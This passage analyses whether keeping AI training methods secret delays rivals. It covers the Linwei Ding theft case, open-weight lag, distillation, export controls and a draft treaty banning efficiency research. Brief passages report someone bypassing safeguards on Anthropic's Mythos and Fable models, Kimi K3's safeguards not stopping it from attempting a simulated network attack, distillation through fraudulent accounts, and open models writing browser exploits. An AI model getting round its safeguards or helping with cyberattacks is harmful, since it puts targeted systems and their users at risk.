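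Prosecutors had more success against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. He copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. During that period, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. One of Zhisuan's documents mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

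Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade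 secret theft tied to ex-Google*).

The stolen files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that lets thousands of chips work together, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The information was therefore mainly about computing infrastructure, not model designs or data recipes. The convictions do not show that anyone in China used it to train a better model.

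The prosecution was also slow. Ding began copying files in May 2022, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and he was sentenced more than four years after the first theft. Punishment that comes so late cannot preserve a delay of several months. It can only deter later thefts, and a sentence of less than a year may not deter someone whom a foreign company or government would pay well.

Court records also give a distorted picture of how secrets leak. Copying 500 files creates logs that investigators can find, but a researcher can remember one sentence without creating any. Cases that reach court are therefore likely to involve large amounts of material, even if most valuable methods leak through conversation.

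### Ideas, recipes and large files

Sparse training, low-precision arithmetic and data selection each include some knowledge that fits in a sentence, some that takes pages of settings and some that exists only as large files. The examples below are all public, but a developer's secrets would take similar forms.

| Method | Idea that fits in a sentence | Recipe with many settings | Large body of code or data |
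|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training | Use many small experts and activate about 3 per cent of them | Learning rates, balancing rules and number of experts at each scale | Software that moves tokens between chips |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Give each small block of numbers its own scaling factor | Which layers to keep in 16 bits, and when to leave 4-bit training | Fast kernels for each type of chip |
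| Data selection | Train the filter on good answers to instructions | Thresholds, mixture of sources and instructions for rewriting | The finished dataset |

Anyone who has heard an idea can take it with them when they leave, and security software is unlikely to detect this. The idea may also be enough for a capable rival to start working in the right direction, as the outline of AlphaFold 2 was for the team behind RoseTTAFold. A small group would get less from an outline, because it has fewer people and less compute to work out the missing details.

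A recipe is harder to remember. A departing researcher may remember that the last layers need higher precision but not the learning rate for every model size. Wrong settings can remove the whole gain, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon. A thief who gets the written recipe has all the settings but may still have to adapt them to a different model, as the developers who adopted DeepSeek's published designs did.

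Large files are the easiest to monitor, and trade-secret law suits them best because copying leaves evidence. They are also the most useful to a thief with few engineers, who can run the code or train on the text without understanding how the developer made it. A trillion tokens of English text takes up roughly 4 terabytes. In spring 2026, hackers took that amount of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner says much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models. The theft also shows that a developer's secrets can be stolen from its contractors.

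Data recipes seem the most likely to stay secret for long, partly because a small team can prepare the data without explaining its choices to the engineers who run the training. To get the full 8 months' delay from a recipe as good as DatologyAI's, the developer would have to keep it from the national laboratory for about 19 months and protect the finished dataset for as long.

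## Routes that need no secret: open weights, distillation and stolen models

Keeping a training method secret delays an actor only if training its own model is the quickest affordable way for that actor to get the capability. In the earlier example, the national laboratory needed 10 months to match the dangerous model with a method worth a factor of 3, and 19 months without it. If an open-weight model with the same capability were released after six months, the laboratory could download it before finishing its own model in either case, so secrecy would cause no delay. If the release came after 12 months, secrecy could cause a delay of at most two months. Even with the secret method, the smaller firm or state would need about 2.4 years to train a matching model, and the small group 5.7 years, so an open release matters far more to them than any training method.

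### What each route costs

Pretraining, the main training run on general text, takes far more compute than the alternatives.

| Route | Example | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at the frontier | GPT-5 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining a leading open-weight model | Kimi K2.5 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Distillation into an existing model | 4 billion tokens, 14 billion parameters | 3 × 10^20 |
| Further training of an open-weight model | 100 million tokens, 40 billion active parameters | 2 × 10^19 |
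| Running a downloaded model | 100 million tokens, 40 billion active parameters | 8 × 10^18 |

Epoch AI estimated the first two figures and labels the one for GPT-5 speculative. The others come from the training-compute formula, with 2 operations instead of 6 for running a model.

The small group's eight H100s could do the distillation in the table in about 29 hours, for less than $500. Generating the 4 billion tokens with a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1 would roughly double the number of operations. But distillation is this cheap only because another company has already pretrained the student. Alibaba used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the compute for the distillation, to train Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the size in the table.

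Further training can also cost much more than the example. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, that would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller firm or state could do a run of that size, but the small group could not.

To run a model, an actor needs enough memory to hold it. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, more than twice the memory of the small group's machine. The group could rent three such machines for $48 an hour, or pay a company that already hosts the model.

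### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combined many tests, it took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in as little as 5 per cent of resampled estimates. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag rises to six months.

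Kimi K2.5 shows that a large gap in compute can mean only a short delay. It scored 148 on the index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. At the delay formula's growth rate, a factor of 4.2 a year, making up a factor of 10 would take 19 months. The actual lag fits much better with the highest estimates of catch-up progress, perhaps because developers of open models also use distillation.

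In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of earlier closed ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

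AISI warns that these results cover only cyber capabilities and can't be extended to others. We therefore can't use them to estimate how soon an open model will match the help that leading models give with biological weapons. AISI also cautions that the lag might not stay this short after the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Later tests suggest that the caution was justified. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 that summer. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, the best American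 models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. Still, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The table compares the earlier estimates with two newer ones listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It also includes a result that yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of tests.

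| Date in 2026 | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | General capability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| June | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| July | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
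| September | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Several | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The newer estimates of the lag are longer, but the tests behind them differ too much to show that the gap is growing. All the estimates may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. Measuring the lag from a model's public release also leaves out any time its developer kept it in-house.

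Open models have harmful cyber capability despite a lag of six or seven months. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

### What distillation can transfer

An actor that can't wait for an open release can try to copy some of a closed model's ability by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by training several smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares the smaller models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

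| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost almost all of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, where guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. A single narrow test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

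Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably distilled from larger ones, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models often do noticeably worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

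Even after distillation, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. A follower therefore still needs to do reinforcement learning, which requires software and a set of problems to train on.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models on a large scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used services that resell it. It linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, it says, industry partners had seen the same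 actors on their own platforms. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its records. Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange, which is 25 times the total it took to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, it would have collected just over a billion tokens, which are unlikely to account for much of its progress.

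In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made the more specific claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. China's Ministry of Commerce later denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

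Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected that the government had offered no evidence. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) also mentions doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable in the 15 days between its release on 1 July and K3's on 16 July. But yaroslavvb's data from 17 June already include a score for Fable 5, so Moonshot may have had at least a month. That would be long enough to add distilled answers late in training, but not to base the whole model on them.

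Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. This could be because K3 was trained on Claude's outputs, but it could also have picked up the name from the many conversations with Claude on web pages.

Distillation may work least well for the capabilities that matter most here. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at cyberattacks because Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so Moonshot could rarely collect answers to them. AISI and CAISI tested the American models without such filters. K3 might equally be weak because it had less compute or less training on security problems, and nobody has run tests to compare these explanations. If the filters are the reason, a developer can let the public use a model and still keep much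 of its dangerous knowledge from those who distill it.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's parameters skips both the training and the wait for an open release. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but only a tiny fraction of those used to train it. Parameters are easier to guard than a short idea because the files are large, but once they leak, nobody can reliably recall them. *The Closing Window* points out that a government cannot verify that every copy of a model is gone, even when the holder cooperates. Guarding training methods therefore does little against a capable state unless the developer also protects its finished models.

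### The cheapest route for each actor

The small group's cheapest route is to run a downloaded model or pay someone who hosts one. It may have to wait longer if it needs a model that runs on a single consumer chip, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models of that size matched the frontier within a year or less. Secret training methods would start to matter to this group only if 5.7 years passed without an open-weight model gaining the capability or a stolen copy reaching the group.

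The obvious choice for the smaller firm or state is to download an open model and train it further. One month of its compute is several times what R1's reinforcement learning used. It would have a reason to pretrain its own model only if open releases fell about 2.4 years behind the frontier.

The national laboratory can also download a model, but it has enough compute to try to reach the capability first. Distillation can make a secret method more important to it. Suppose distillation makes the laboratory's training three times as efficient and, optimistically, combines fully with the secret method. Without the secret method, the laboratory would reach the capability in about 10 months instead of 19. With the secret method, it would take about one month plus the training run. Six months of secrecy would therefore delay the laboratory by about five months, whereas it caused no delay when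 the laboratory could not distil.

If leading developers restricted their best models to trusted customers, the laboratory would lose this help. Secret methods would then be the main barrier, as long as no open model matched the capability in the meantime, the leaders' models were safe from theft, and the methods stayed exclusive for more than 10 months.

Secrecy may also delay the smaller actors indirectly, by slowing the companies that release the best open models. These companies have budgets similar to the national laboratory's and lack the same secret methods. If the leaders kept every new method exclusive for six months, the earlier estimate implies a delay of up to 4.6 months for these companies, and so for everyone who waits for their models. The measured lag probably already includes some of this delay, since the leaders do keep methods secret.

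The future lag also depends on whether those companies keep releasing their models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered, while Baidu began releasing open models after the success of R1. If they all stopped, anyone could still use the models already in circulation, so only access to capabilities that no open model has yet would be restricted.

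## Compute thresholds, export law and proposals to restrict efficiency research

An actor that wants a capability no open model has yet may have to train its own model, and compute thresholds and chip controls apply to that training. More efficient training methods weaken both barriers by reducing the compute needed. Whether secrecy keeps these barriers effective depends on who has the methods.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

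Suppose again that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's public methods. If that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a threshold of T FLOP after

years = ln(10^26 / T) / ln r

Published estimates of r run from 3 to about 60, and the study behind the highest figure had a median of 16.

| Requirement falls to | r = 3 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
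| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 20 months | 13 months |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

The California and New York thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, so any improvement in training methods would put a model with this capability below them. To keep covering it, those states would have to lower their thresholds within a year to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slowest rate of improvement, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the fastest.

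Some experts want to raise the EU threshold instead. Ansari cites a proposal to set it at 10^26 and review it regularly, because the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Raising and lowering the threshold both make sense, but for different purposes, and a single number can't serve both for long. It has to rise as the few most advanced developers use more compute if it is meant to pick out only them, but it has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover everyone who could train a model with a particular dangerous capability.

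### Who knows the method

If someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 3, the requirement falls from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone. Regulators can read the paper, have the method tested and lower the threshold to match. If the developer keeps the method secret, the old threshold still works for other developers, but the one with the method can reach the capability below it. A regulator who doesn't know about the method has no reason to lower the threshold. Lowering it anyway as a precaution would also cover developers whose models are far from the capability.

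A secret method that makes training only 4 per cent more efficient barely changes what anyone can build, but it can affect which legal duties apply to a developer just under a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4, trained with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the EU's threshold if its training had been 4 per cent less efficient.

Regulators could ask developers to disclose their methods in confidence, though every disclosure adds people who might leak them. Regulators could also test finished models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does before release, by agreement with developers. Ansari notes that this approach avoids outdated thresholds but works only while developers are willing to take part.

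Chip controls work differently, because they are meant to preserve a gap in computing power. If the leader has a tenfold advantage over the national laboratory and keeps secret a training method that is three times as efficient, its effective advantage grows to thirtyfold. If the laboratory invents the method instead, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold until it copies the method, and then returns to tenfold.

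Chinese developers have so far made such copying easy by publishing much of their work. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and could restrict its companies' future models. If it also stopped them from publishing methods, American developers would have to rediscover each one, and the chip controls would be less effective until they did.

Even after the leader copies such a method, the laboratory still has it and reaches the fixed capability sooner. American secrecy does not stop the restricted side from using methods it invents itself.

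### Laws that keep know-how from foreigners

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending it abroad can require a licence, and so can sharing it with a foreign colleague in the United States, even in conversation. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, because the law treats the disclosure as an export to the colleague's home country. The deemed export rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent US residence.

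Export rules generally exclude information that is already public and basic research results that the researchers intend to publish. Export law can therefore help a developer keep a method secret, but it rarely stops a developer that wants to publish. It also cannot withdraw the sparse designs, 4-bit recipes and data filters that are already public.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, one of two older laws that can impose secrecy, lets the government order an inventor not to disclose, publish or use an invention described in a patent application. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. The Act is poorly suited to training methods because a developer that wants to hide a data filter has no reason to apply for a patent on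 it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar law for AI training methods would raise the same question.

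### What US law covers now

No American export rule appears to name training methods as a controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, came closest. It controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not the methods that produced them. The November 2026 rule on rented chips removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

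The November rule also covers "associated" software and technology, which most naturally means the know-how behind the chips, not the methods of customers who train models on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so the details may change.

The government can also act against one company without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that particular exports now need a licence. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find and exploit unknown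 software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. By the next day it had shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June a third letter lifted the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports.

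Such letters are not new, but Just Security, an online law journal, called this one's breadth unprecedented and noted that no export control had previously covered access to these models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The letter relied partly on a legal power to impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A training method could plausibly count as such a technology, so the government might be able to send a similar letter about one.

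Complying would be harder than switching off a model, which Anthropic could do, because a company's foreign researchers would still know methods such as a learning-rate rule. The company would have to get licences for them or move them to other work, and some might leave the country with what they know. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

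In the 1990s the United States tried to control know-how by treating strong encryption as a munition and restricting its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Efficiency methods could spread the same way. But encryption runs on any computer, while an actor with a stolen training method still needs a lot of specialised chips, though fewer as methods improve.

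### A draft treaty that bans efficiency research

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose restricting efficiency research. Their draft agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs it.

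| Activity | Rule in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Anything smaller than the small group's largest run |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, inspectors on site, approved techniques only | The smaller firm or state's largest run, at the upper limit |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | The national laboratory's 10^25 FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, at roughly 2 × 10^23 |
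| Owning more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities | The small group's eight H100s would be exempt |

Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Using lower-precision arithmetic would not help a developer stay under the limits, because every operation counts in full whatever its format.

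Efficiency research would undo this design. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs only a third as many chips each year to train the same model in the same time. Within three years, a single H100 could do what 16 can do today, or within one year if efficiency improved 16-fold annually. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

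They also worry that a single discovery can match years of ordinary progress and arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than today's models, in which case no threshold based on current methods would work.

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
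- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning researchers may do it under monitoring, or as prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes architectures, optimisers, data curation and ways of splitting work between chips, so the ban could cover improvements to nearly every method in the earlier sections. The draft allows research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars.

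Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Informants would get legal protection and could claim asylum. Developers would also have to show their training code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. An unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think restricting efficiency research is feasible because few people do it. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. The first figure is based partly on the 2,708 contributors credited for six well-known models. They admit that a small project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

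The inspections would also weaken the secrecy that developers have now. A company could use an unpublished method above 10^22 FLOP only if the method was on the approved list, and both American and Chinese inspectors would see the code. The inspectors could not take files away, but they could remember a method simple enough to describe in a sentence. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the agreement's drawbacks. Leaks would matter less if nobody could legally use the methods in larger runs, but they could help a country that later withdrew.

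### Whether compute limits need a research ban

Peter Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He rates continued progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make a published technique secret again. Hidden chips, by contrast, can in principle be found.

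Most of the innovations in his earlier catalogue took less than 10^22 FLOP, the amount the draft would let anyone use without approval. This supports the claim that limits on compute would not stop the research.

A ban on efficiency research could achieve much more than secrecy, because it would prevent most new methods from being developed instead of only slowing their spread. Six months of secrecy across the industry adds at most 4.6 months to the national laboratory's wait of 19 months, while an end to all progress in methods would extend the wait to nearly seven years. If hidden research continued despite a ban and improved methods by a factor of 1.2 a year, the wait would still be about 4.4 years.

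That calculation assumes that countries obey the ban, and Barnett describes several ways it could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research programmes, and its rivals would have to trust that it was complying. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

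Barnett does not recommend limiting research today. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, follow what AI systems can do, and start talks between the United States and China. These steps would keep a later halt possible, but methods would continue to improve while governments prepared for it.

### Objections to thresholds and to the ban

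In her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that a fixed compute threshold is likely to miss dangerous models, because the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training let small models outperform much larger ones, and a count of training operations leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. She suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using indices that combine compute with other signs of risk.

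The evidence on efficiency mostly supports her. For example, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread among models from the same developer and period. Ansari adds that developers may be able to get around thresholds by distilling a stronger model, fine-tuning an existing one or spreading training across reporting boundaries.

Scher and colleagues agree that compute is only a proxy. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate its training FLOP in advance. On this view, a threshold is a way to select training runs for closer scrutiny. That is a good defence of the American and European laws, under which the developer of a harmless model above the threshold mainly has to do some paperwork. It is a weaker defence of a ban, which would stop the harmless model altogether and could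 still miss a dangerous one below the threshold.

The draft's technical body could exempt safe projects, and its head could change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Changing thresholds would answer part of Hooker's criticism, but the body would still have to know which methods people were using.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Under the research ban, permitted research would be hard to separate from forbidden research. For example, a team working on drug discovery may develop an optimiser that trains a chatbot just as efficiently. Watching 5,000 employees would not be enough, because useful ideas can also come from outside the leading companies, as Muon did from an independent researcher.

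Critics may also fear that governments would misuse the power to monitor data centres and question scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence to a few people at one company. This reply depends on their view that superintelligence may arrive soon and that its developers could not control it safely. Someone mainly worried about a small group with a biological weapon might accept much narrower limits, such as restrictions on models trained on biological data.

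The most immediate obstacle is that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures. Until governments agree to more than that, developers will mostly decide for themselves which efficiency methods to publish.
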